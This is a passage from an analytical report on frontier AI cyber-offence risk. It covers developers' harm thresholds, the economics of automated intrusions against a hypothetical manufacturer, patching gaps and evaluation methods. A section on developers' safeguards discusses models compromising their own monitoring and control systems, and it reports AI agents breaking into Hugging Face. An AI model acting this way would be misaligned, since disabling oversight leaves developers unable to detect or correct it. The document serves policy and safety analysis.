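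The risk is also hard to measure. A test network can show whether an agent reaches its goal, but the harm also depends on how many real companies have similar weaknesses. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI accepts that some tests can help rule a capability out, but that a high score does not establish that a model has crossed the threshold. When OpenAI has been unable to rule a capability out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed the threshold as a precaution. A High or Critical rating may therefore reflect OpenAI's uncertainty as much as any ability the model has demonstrated.

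### Skilled labour as the limit on attacks

Skilled attackers can take weeks to get from a warehouse laptop to Norcote's valve designs, and during that time they are not attacking other companies. Such people are scarce, expect a large share of the proceeds and sometimes go to prison. Some badly defended companies have probably escaped serious attack only because no capable attacker has had time to attack them. These are the bottlenecks referred to in OpenAI's High threshold, and a model that removed them could multiply the number of attacks without making any of them more sophisticated.

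If attackers make *N* attempts in a year, a fraction *p* of those attempts succeed, and each success does harm worth *L* on average, the year's total harm is *N* × *p* × *L*. When people do the work, *N* equals the skilled hours available divided by the hours each attempt takes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 skilled criminals each work 2,000 hours a year, and that an attempt to compromise a company takes 1,000 hours. Their combined million hours allow 1,000 attempts a year. If 20 per cent succeed and each success costs the company $5 million, 200 companies lose a total of $1 billion.

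Now suppose that agents take over 95 per cent of the work, leaving people to choose targets, correct mistakes and collect the money. Each attempt takes 50 hours of skilled human work, so the same 500 criminals can make 20,000 attempts. Only 10 per cent succeed, half the experts' rate, but 2,000 companies now lose a total of $10 billion, ten times as much as before.

If agents do a share *a* of the work, the same number of people can support 1/(1 − *a*) times as many attempts. That is 10 times as many when agents do 90 per cent of the work, 20 times at 95 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. Automating the last few per cent therefore matters a great deal, which gives developers a reason to single out end-to-end automation. If an agent does everything except negotiate the ransom, for example, the number of attacks a gang can carry out is still limited by how many negotiations its members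 can handle.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each successful compromise caused $5 million in damage, it would take 40,000 of them to reach $200 billion.

| | People do all the work | Agents do 95 per cent | Enough to cause $200 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled hours per attempt | 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
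| Success rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Total harm at $5 million each | $1 billion | $10 billion | $200 billion |

The last column is hard to believe. Attackers would need to find 40,000 companies that each had $5 million to lose, and the first few thousand victims would alert the others. Separate attacks on companies like Norcote could do enormous damage without reaching OpenAI's figure.

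An attack on a shared supplier could make up the difference. If 40,000 companies run their payroll and orders through one provider, and its failure costs each of them $5 million, one successful attack would do $200 billion of harm. Automation also makes it more likely that an attacker will disable a supplier by accident. Suppose that one successful attack in 2,000 does this, at a cost of $10 billion to the supplier's customers. With 200 successful attacks a year, it would happen about once a decade on average, and with 2,000, about once a year. The true increase might be smaller, because large suppliers tend to defend themselves better than Norcote does and a clumsy agent might never get into one.

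It is also possible that skilled labour isn't the main limit. A ransom gang has to find victims who will pay and then move the money without the police tracing it, and an agent's skill at breaking into networks makes neither task easier. If those tasks are the main limit, a gang could attack twenty times as many companies and earn little more, so it would have little reason to continue at that scale. This objection is strong for extortion but weaker for sabotage, since a saboteur doesn't need anyone to pay. It also doesn't help Norcote much, because its factories stop whether or not the attacker collects a ransom.

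The formula also assumes that defenses stay the same, although defenders will have AI too. It adds together the work of many attackers, and not everyone agrees that this is the right way to judge a model. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as an open question how to define uplift that accumulates across many novices, as opposed to uplift that helps a single actor carry out one very large attack.

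### How much harm is catastrophic

Meta gives no figure for "catastrophic". OpenAI says it deliberately set its 2025 bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The bar's dollar threshold, hundreds of billions, is at least 200 times the $1 billion in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

OpenAI (2026) says that the newer document follows the law, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for managing the risks the company considers most serious. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the promised revision of that framework was under way in August 2026, and the revised version may not keep the higher bar.

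The lower bar resembles the one in California's Senate Bill 53. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition as the California bill, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

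California and New York both first considered a higher casualty threshold than the 50 in their final laws. An earlier draft of California's law set it at more than 100 people, according to a State Assembly analysis, and New York's act set it at 100 or more before its amendment, according to the financial news site PYMNTS. The financial threshold was $1 billion in both versions. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed AI legislation with a definition in line with California's. The European Union's Code of Practice lists cyber offence among the systemic risks that its signatories must assess, but sets no casualty or financial threshold.

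| Document | Casualties | Money | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
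| New York, RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | No |

The single-incident requirement could exclude the kind of harm described in the argument about labour. In the illustration, 2,000 companies lose a total of $10 billion, ten times California's threshold, but each attack costs only $5 million. None of these losses would count unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. The state laws do cover an attack on a shared supplier, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. For weapons, they require only that the model provide expert-level assistance.

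Three real attacks show roughly how demanding the figures are. In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian supplier of tax software to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. In February 2024, criminals disabled Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical payments. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put its own costs for that year at about $3.1 billion. In 2025, an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and affected some 5,000 organisations.

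All three losses exceeded a billion dollars, and AI had no known part in any of the attacks. It is less certain that all three would meet the legal threshold. Both states count intangible property, which should cover stolen designs, but much of Jaguar Land Rover's loss came from cars it did not build. New York's law also excludes falls in a company's share value. The losses look small compared with OpenAI's 2025 threshold, since it would take twenty attacks on the scale of NotPetya to reach $200 billion. No cyberattack has killed thousands of people, which a biological weapon might do.

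In each of the three cases, many organisations depended on the company or software the attackers compromised. If Norcote failed, its customers would have to find another valve supplier, but thousands of other businesses would not have to stop work. A single attack on the right victim could therefore reach the financial threshold, but reaching OpenAI's higher figure would take either an attack on a supplier more important than any that attackers have yet disabled or a very large number of ordinary intrusions. OpenAI can still defend the listing, because it defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. A model might do that even if no single attack could cause $200 billion of harm. This defence depends on the increase being large, and nobody has measured it.

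Some critics think developers set their thresholds for action too high. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Meta's 2025 threshold for cyber outcomes "seems very high". The threshold excluded attacks on careless companies, no matter how much money those companies lost.

### Whether the outcome is new

Breaking into a large company is not new, and the attackers who disabled Change Healthcare had no known help from a frontier model. Meta and OpenAI both account for this by asking whether the outcome is new at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. A skilled gang could rob Norcote today, but it could not rob 2,000 similar companies in a year. A beginner working alone probably could not rob even one, and nobody can hire a competent gang for a few hundred dollars.

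These qualifications could make the criterion too easy to meet. If an attack on Norcote normally costs $100,000, an attack for $95,000 would qualify because it has never been possible "for that cost", but nobody would call it a new danger. Meta's 2025 scenario required the price to be "significantly less", whereas OpenAI's framework sets no minimum improvement. A sensible minimum would depend on how much the change adds to total harm. Cutting the price by five per cent would hardly affect the number of attacks, but cutting skilled labour by 95 per cent raised total harm in the illustration from $1 billion to $10 billion.

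The criterion also fits poorly with OpenAI's own levels, because only Critical involves a "qualitatively new" threat. At the High level, the claim that the outcome is net new can rest only on the number of attacks, their cost and who carries them out. That satisfies the wording, but anyone who doubts the arithmetic about labour has good reason to doubt whether High cyber capabilities belong on the list.

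Whether a capability counts as new also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's criterion uses existing tools and resources "without access to frontier AI", such as those available in 2021. Meta's 2025 criterion referred only to existing tools and resources. Read literally, that included any AI that criminals were already using, so each new model would be compared with a more dangerous baseline. Meta's 2026 criterion excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison.

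Suppose that an attack on Norcote cost $100,000 in 2021. By 2026, criminals using other companies' models can do it for $20,000, and a new model would reduce the cost to $15,000. That is 85 per cent less than in 2021, but only 25 per cent less than criminals can already achieve. A developer might fairly object that the comparison with 2021 blames its model for a danger that its competitors created. But if every developer compared its model only with those already available, a series of modest reductions could make attacks very cheap without any one model appearing to change much.

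The baselines of OpenAI and Meta can also diverge over time. A tool built in 2025 without any AI would raise Meta's current baseline, because an attacker in a world without general-purpose AI could still have it, but it would not raise the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's example. Meta's approach isolates the effect of AI better, but it requires guessing what attackers would be doing today if nobody had invented general-purpose AI. A fixed year is easier to apply but becomes less informative as ordinary hacking tools improve. OpenAI includes the 2021 baseline in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, while its High threshold for cyber refers only to "existing bottlenecks", with no date.

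California and New York have a similar but narrower rule. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that a model provides if people can get much the same information from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its chatbot's attack advice by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice. The exception covers only information, so it would do little to help the developer of an agent that carried out the attack itself.

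### Speed and repair

The two conditions in the last criterion are joined by "or", so an attack can qualify by meeting either one. If an attacker makes Norcote's files unusable, the company is harmed at once, although it can repair much of the damage from its backups. If an attacker copies the valve designs, Norcote may notice nothing for months, but no backup can make the designs secret again. Jaguar Land Rover's factories restarted, and the harm was mainly what the company and its suppliers lost in the meantime.

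The whole campaign is harder to fit under this criterion than any one attack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a developer offers its model through an API, an online connection that keeps the model on the developer's own computers. Misuse would probably start small, and the developer would notice and could then withdraw the model. If criminals robbed 2,000 companies over a year, the first twenty thefts might be enough warning to prevent most of the rest. On this view, the harm from many attacks is gradual and partly preventable, so it resembles the harms that Meta leaves to its other processes.

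This is a good argument as long as the developer can withdraw the model and investigators can discover the early attacks and trace them to it. Withdrawal is impossible once the model's weights are public or stolen. This matters particularly to Meta, which said in 2025 that it intended to keep releasing models openly and still allows for open releases in its current framework. Discovery is also uncertain, because Norcote might not know that it had lost its designs.

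Defenders can also react only if the attacks come slowly enough. If an attempt takes an agent ten hours and an attacker runs 1,000 agents at once, 20,000 attempts take 200 hours, or a little over eight days. OpenAI warned in August 2026 of attacks at "unprecedented speed and scale", and the Frontier Model Forum has raised the possibility that autonomous attacks could overwhelm human defenders. However, a developer watching its own API would have a good chance of noticing a customer with 1,000 agents breaking into companies. The criterion therefore fits models with public weights much better than models that stay on a developer's servers. An attack on a shared supplier meets it in both cases, because the first successful attack would do the damage.

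### The developer's own safeguards

OpenAI's second reason for worrying about this capability is the risk to developers' own safety controls. Developers limit what their models can reach during training and testing, and use other software to monitor what the models do. These controls run on computers, as do the systems that stop users from getting help with biological weapons, so a model with strong enough hacking skills might be able to get past them. OpenAI warns in its framework that such a model, if it could also act for long periods without human direction, "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

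An AI developer is itself a corporate-scale environment, with employees, servers and a login system, so the abilities that would get an agent through Norcote's network could also help it in OpenAI's. The harm from stealing Norcote's designs would be limited to the loss of those designs, but a model that disabled its developer's monitoring could leave the company unable to tell whether any of its other safeguards still worked. A single success against one developer would be enough to cause this harm, so the calculations about labour and average losses do not apply.

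OpenAI's 2025 framework reflects this concern. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Cyber is the only one for which the High level requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company.

Meta raises a similar concern in its 2026 framework, which has a separate section on loss of control. One catastrophic outcome in that section is that people can no longer monitor an AI system while it operates. Meta lists disabling or corrupting the systems that oversee the model among the abilities that could lead to this outcome. Classifying this ability under loss of control separates it from crimes against other companies, but may hide how much the two have in common, since a model that is good at one is likely to be better at the other.

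An ability to get past safeguards does no harm unless the model or a person uses it. OpenAI allows for this by tying the danger to long-range autonomy. The need for someone to use the ability is somewhat less reassuring now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. A spy inside the company could also use a model to get past the company's safeguards, even if the model had no inclination to do so.

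A developer has advantages that Norcote lacks. It can cut the model off from other systems, limit its tools and record everything it does. It also has only one network to protect, whereas a criminal with an agent can choose among thousands of victims. A successful attack on a careful developer is therefore probably much less likely than one on an ordinary manufacturer. OpenAI's argument holds even if such an attack is unlikely, because the company would also lose its safeguards against every other risk it tracks, including biological weapons.

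## Whether AI-assisted defence offsets AI-assisted attack

The calculations about skilled labour assumed that defences stayed the same, but Norcote, its suppliers and the firms that write its software may have better AI models than the criminals. Whether the defenders' gains offset the attackers' depends on the offence-defence balance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders.

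The term "offence-defence balance" comes from military studies, where it compares what each side must invest to win. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists several other meanings in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), including how much damage attacks do, how vulnerable each side is, and how difficult an operation is. These can move in opposite directions. For example, AI might help Norcote stop more intrusions while making the few that succeed faster and more expensive. Lohn doubts that working out which side the balance favours is useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is reasonable advice for policymakers, but a developer assessing a capability's danger still needs to know which way AI is moving the balance.

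### How the balance changes with scale

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in 2019 what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they concluded that in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot. The pattern doesn't hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation across military examples, with missiles probably favouring the attacker.

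As attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, the attackers can benefit at first and the defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side, searching independently, has the same probability *p* of finding any one of them. If defenders immediately fix everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they alone have found, which is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) on average. That number rises until *p* reaches 0.5, and then falls.

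The number of flaws attackers can use may never fall if defenders are slow to fix them. If defenders fix only a fraction *f* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the number becomes 100 × *p* × (1 − *fp*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix all they find | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
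| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 74 |

If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, better search tools for both sides always leave attackers with more flaws to exploit. Whether AI-assisted defence can offset AI-assisted attack therefore depends at least as much on repairing flaws as on finding them.

In practice, separate searches for software flaws tend to find some of the same ones. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, have seen AI tools find flaws that other researchers later found independently. This overlap helps defenders who make repairs promptly, because they will often have fixed the flaws that attackers go on to find, but it is bad for everyone else.

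### Owners can search first

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, made the case for AI-assisted defence to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, argued that AI systems can act as "friendly attackers" that find weaknesses before criminals do, and can also write patches, sort through alarms and help programmers avoid mistakes. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Defense Factory*, emphasising that defenders can give agents direct access to their own code. Both have an interest in the conclusion, since the Forum represents AI developers and OpenAI sells security models.

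The argument that AI-assisted defence offsets AI-assisted attack is clearly strong at Norcote. An intruder has to work out the network's layout from a single compromised laptop, while Norcote could give an AI agent a full map and have it check every account and server overnight. Fixing a weakness also protects against every later attacker who would have used it.

Norcote can also watch its own network. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses AI to examine almost all of its initial security alerts and has connected some to limited automatic responses, but that people still make the high-impact decisions. Waiting for a person to decide may be too slow against a fast attack. In the earlier example of a forty-minute theft, software that cut off the server automatically would have saved the valve designs. But the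 same software could stop a factory because of a false alarm, so many companies will hesitate to use it.

The most impressive defensive results so far come from GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's researchers used to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the web browser Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated all of them high severity. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, described the browser as "one of the world's most hardened and scrutinized codebases" at the start of the year (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). Several generations of AI models had already helped to harden it further. The result shows that defenders can still find many flaws, but also that even a very well-tested program can contain serious ones.

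OpenAI's other target was the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many companies use on their servers. In mid-October, one group of agents picked out the roughly 7 per cent of the code that mattered most for security, and a second listed 2,308 possible flaws in it within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these, wrote exploits for the most promising and drafted patches. The run produced working exploits for 948 distinct flaws and cost $1.2 million in computing charges, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). NDTV reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown, and that by the model's release in November 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers with proposed patches.

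Each flaw lets someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Such flaws would help an intruder gain privileges inside Norcote, but not get in or recognise the valve designs. The results also come largely from OpenAI itself, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes independent verification as limited. In an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of 200 claimed successes had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI's security researchers now review every exploit and patch before it goes to the maintainers, and the computing bill does not include this substantial skilled work.

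### How many of the flaws have been fixed

Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Mozilla has fixed more than 60 of the Firefox flaws, while ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that it has fixed all 81. Either figure is a good result for a browser whose maker can send updates directly to users.

Progress on Linux is harder to judge. Ten days after the run began, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of the kernel and were preparing patches for another 43, while 299 were under public discussion. The 61 and the 299 add up to 360, the number of flaws that were already known, so those 61 patches may have fixed flaws that other people had already reported. These figures don't show how many of the 588 new flaws now have a fix.

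An earlier effort by Anthropic had a much worse backlog. It used the model Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 verified flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites a calculation by the security company Tuskira that the effort was verifying about 25 flaws a day while maintainers fixed about one and a half. At that pace, maintainers would need about 1,000 days to fix the remaining 1,499, even with no new reports.

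This comparison is somewhat unfair to the maintainers. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Tuskira treats the share patched, about 6 per cent, as a minimum because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Better-staffed projects have also sped up. TechSpot (2026) reports that Linux developers now fix nearly 2,000 catalogued flaws per release, up from about 500 for several years before. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". Small projects have less capacity to speed up. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a review of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers.

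### Attackers need only one way in

If Norcote has 50 weaknesses and AI-assisted testing removes 45, an attacker who finds any of the other five can still get in. AI also makes the search cheaper. The Linux run cost about $1,280 per exploit, whereas competitions have paid researchers between $20,000 and $70,000 for one of the same kind. An attacker who wanted only one would probably pay more than $1,280, since that average spreads the search cost across all 948, but might still pay far less than before.

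To compromise a whole company, an attacker has to complete every stage, so the saying that attackers need to succeed only once is misleading here. If better defences reduced the chance of success at each of the five stages from the earlier 80 per cent to 60 per cent, the overall chance would fall from 33 per cent to 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Moderate improvements throughout the network can therefore substantially reduce the risk, even if none of them is enough by itself.

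Slow repairs are a more serious problem. A company's exposure to a flaw can be measured as the number of days it takes to install a fix minus the number of days attackers take to exploit the flaw, both counted from the day the flaw becomes public. If the result is negative, the company installs the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw and is not exposed.

| Days to install a fix | Days to exploit the flaw | Days of exposure |
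|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 1 | 29 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

If Norcote takes 30 days to install a fix and AI cuts the time to exploit the flaw from 20 days to one, its exposure rises from 10 days to 29. To get back to 10, Norcote would have to install the fix in 11 days. Once attackers need only a day, working even faster after publication can add at most one more day of exposure, so the exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly Norcote installs the fix.

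One day is a realistic figure. Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Attackers sometimes start even earlier. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, Gunnar Hellekson, who manages Red Hat's version of Linux, said that by some measures exploitation now begins seven days before defenders know a flaw exists.

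### How fast companies install fixes

Hellekson, whose company Red Hat sells help with patching, estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. If exploitation begins seven days before disclosure, the average exposure would be more than 47 days, though the two figures may describe different sets of flaws. Tuskira estimates that a fix takes three to five months to go from a private report of the flaw to running inside a company. This includes the maintainer's work, so it isn't directly comparable with Hellekson's figure. Companies commonly spend two to six weeks of that time testing the fix, because a patch can break working software.

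Neither estimate comes from a representative survey that tracked the same flaws across many companies. TechTarget's *Over 600 CVEs* describes a survey from early 2025 that asked organisations to rate themselves. Only 33 per cent considered themselves "completely effective" at installing patches and checking that they worked, and that was before AI began finding flaws in large numbers. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month in 2025 and nearly 1,100 in November 2026, although the work for companies grew by less than that because a single patch can fix many flaws.

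Officials expect much faster patching. In November the US government gave federal agencies three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Norcote might manage that for its office laptops, but it could hardly do so for the servers that schedule its production lines, where a bad patch might do as much damage as an attack.

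Rushing can also produce poor fixes. The security company Terra Security found that the share of open-source fixes needing another fix within 90 days rose from under 0.5 per cent to 2.3 per cent in 2026, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'*. Terra did not attribute the increase directly to AI, and closer scrutiny of patches may explain part of it.

Attackers won't necessarily exploit an exposed flaw. Only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November were on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. A company that fixed those first would remove much of its immediate risk. But the list can include only flaws whose exploitation somebody has noticed, and cheap exploits may make it worthwhile for criminals to use flaws they used to ignore.

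### The defender's window

OpenAI argues that defenders are ahead for now. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". Developers can offer their most capable models to trusted defenders first. Attackers without access have to wait for similar abilities to appear in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Defenders can use the delay to find and fix flaws.

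The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on networks, which are closer to the compromise of a company like Norcote, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because it is based on fewer scenarios. AISI also warns that its tests may slightly underestimate the open models, since it did not tune those models for the tasks.

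AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, open models' lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. With the 2025 lag, the ratio would have been 2.4 to 4.4. Two later closed models beat the trend, so the current gap may be larger than this calculation implies.

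The window helps defenders only if they can finish their repairs within it. If the lag is seven months and a fix takes three to reach companies, defenders have four months to spare, but if the lag is four months and the fix takes five, attackers have a month to use the flaw. Tuskira's figure of three to five months starts when someone reports the flaw, so it excludes the time spent finding it. The window therefore looks long enough for Firefox, where Mozilla fixes flaws quickly, but far too short for an understaffed project with a backlog of several years.

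It also protects only flaws that weaker models can't find and that nobody has disclosed. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to one of the models AISI tested, has already helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and OpenAI expects that "even less capable models" may then be able to write the exploit. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says attackers "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm" (quoted in Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026).

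Many defenders don't have access to the best models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of advanced security requests, while the specialised version available to vetted customers completed 95 per cent. A criminal can avoid such refusals by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. Without special access, Norcote's security team could get less help with some tasks than its attacker.

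### Which companies gain

Large software makers and cloud providers probably gain the most, because they own their code, employ people who can repair it and can often update customers' systems themselves. Norcote benefits indirectly through its browsers and rented servers, but its five-person team still has to test patches for the factories and correct mistakes that no software maker can fix for it, such as an old account that nobody closed. An agent could help find those mistakes, but the team would need time to fix them.

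Small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are likely to do worst. Meserole expects automation to make more of them worth attacking, and some have old equipment that they cannot patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only companies that invest in defence. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise model access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. But a subsidised model will mostly give them a longer list of repairs unless they also have people to carry them out.

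AI could therefore favour defenders at a browser maker but attackers at a rural hospital. This matters for how the category is defined, because the companies that met Meta's 2025 standard of protection are the most likely to keep up with AI-assisted attacks, while Meta's 2026 wording includes many that won't.

### What would show the balance moving

Searching the same program repeatedly with stronger models would be a better test of whether defence offsets attack than counting discovered flaws. The count rises both when software is getting safer and when attackers are getting more opportunities. If repeated searches found fewer serious flaws after each round of repairs, that would indicate that defenders were reducing the number left to find. The 81 new flaws found in Firefox suggest that defenders are not yet close to this point.

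Exposure would be easy to track if someone recorded when attackers first exploited each flaw and when companies of different sizes installed the fix. An average across all companies could hide a growing gap between Mozilla and the hospital. Google's threat analysts reported in October that monthly disclosures of flaws had more than doubled since the start of the year and that the number of exploited flaws was following a similar path. If so, attackers are exploiting about the same share of a much larger total, which leaves companies that patch slowly exposed to more exploited flaws.

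Patching data would still miss intrusions that begin with a stolen password or a badly configured server. The most informative figure would be the share of attempted intrusions that end in a completed theft or ransom, broken down by the size of the victim. This is difficult to collect because companies often don't notice failed attempts and have little reason to publish successful ones. The number of attempts would also matter. If attempts rose twentyfold while the success rate fell by 90%, twice as many intrusions would succeed even though defenders stopped a larger share of them.

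## How tests measure the capability, and what models have scored

Companies seldom publish details of attacks on them, so most of the evidence about what models can do comes from staged tests. The easiest are quizzes about computer security, which no longer separate the leading models. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published by Meta in April 2026, reports that Meta's model Muse Spark scored 89.8 per cent on WMDP-Cyber, a knowledge test, while GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 90.1 and 90.5 per cent. Scores differed much more on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of them on single tries, while Anthropic reported 93 per cent for Opus 4.6 on 37 of the same puzzles.

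Tests in which a model acts can be roughly ordered by how closely they resemble an attack on Norcote. Puzzles are the least similar, followed by tests on single flaws in real software, networks of many machines, and networks with active defences. Tests closer to such an attack cost more to build.

### Puzzles and single flaws

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, gives an agent a small target with a deliberately planted weakness. To prove it has exploited the weakness, the agent returns a hidden text string, which a computer can check. Testers can repeat CTFs easily and use them to measure many skills separately. But a solution always exists, there is usually only one machine, and nobody is looking for intruders.

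AISI sorts its 96 short cyber tasks into four levels. The lowest suits someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the highest normally calls for an expert with at least ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and completed their first expert-level ones in 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

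OpenAI's puzzle scores rose even faster. Axios reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on the company's CTF exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI built the later model for long programming tasks, so part of the increase may reflect persistence more than new knowledge of security. An intruder at Norcote would also need persistence, but a puzzle tests only a little of it.

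High puzzle scores are now weak evidence of danger, because so many models achieve them. A low score still suggests that a model lacks the capability, since a model that cannot take over one vulnerable machine is unlikely to get through a network of them.

Some tests use single real flaws in software that people use, rather than puzzles designed for the test. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws found since 2023 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored far lower. On CyberGym, which uses known flaws in open-source projects, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent and Muse Spark 43.5.

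These tests are more realistic than puzzles because they use large, unsimplified software. But they measure the skill behind Meta's Cyber 2, and a model can have that skill without being able to get through a company's network.

### Networks of many machines

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing whether an agent can navigate it. Testers can record how many steps the agent completes, as well as whether it finishes, to see where it fails.

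Ranges are much smaller than real company networks. Norcote has about 2,500 computers and servers, while most published test networks have between 20 and 50 machines. A small network has fewer false trails and far fewer files, which makes the valuable files easier to recognise. The number of machines alone may not matter greatly, because hundreds of Norcote's laptops are nearly identical.

Like a puzzle, a range is designed with a complete route to the goal, so an agent that keeps looking will eventually find something. Norcote may have several such routes or none, and range tests cannot measure how often a real company has one.

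In the highest level of test, people or automated systems also respond to alarms by disabling accounts and disconnecting machines. Only these tests can show whether an agent could steal from a company that was trying to stop it.

### Meta's test procedure

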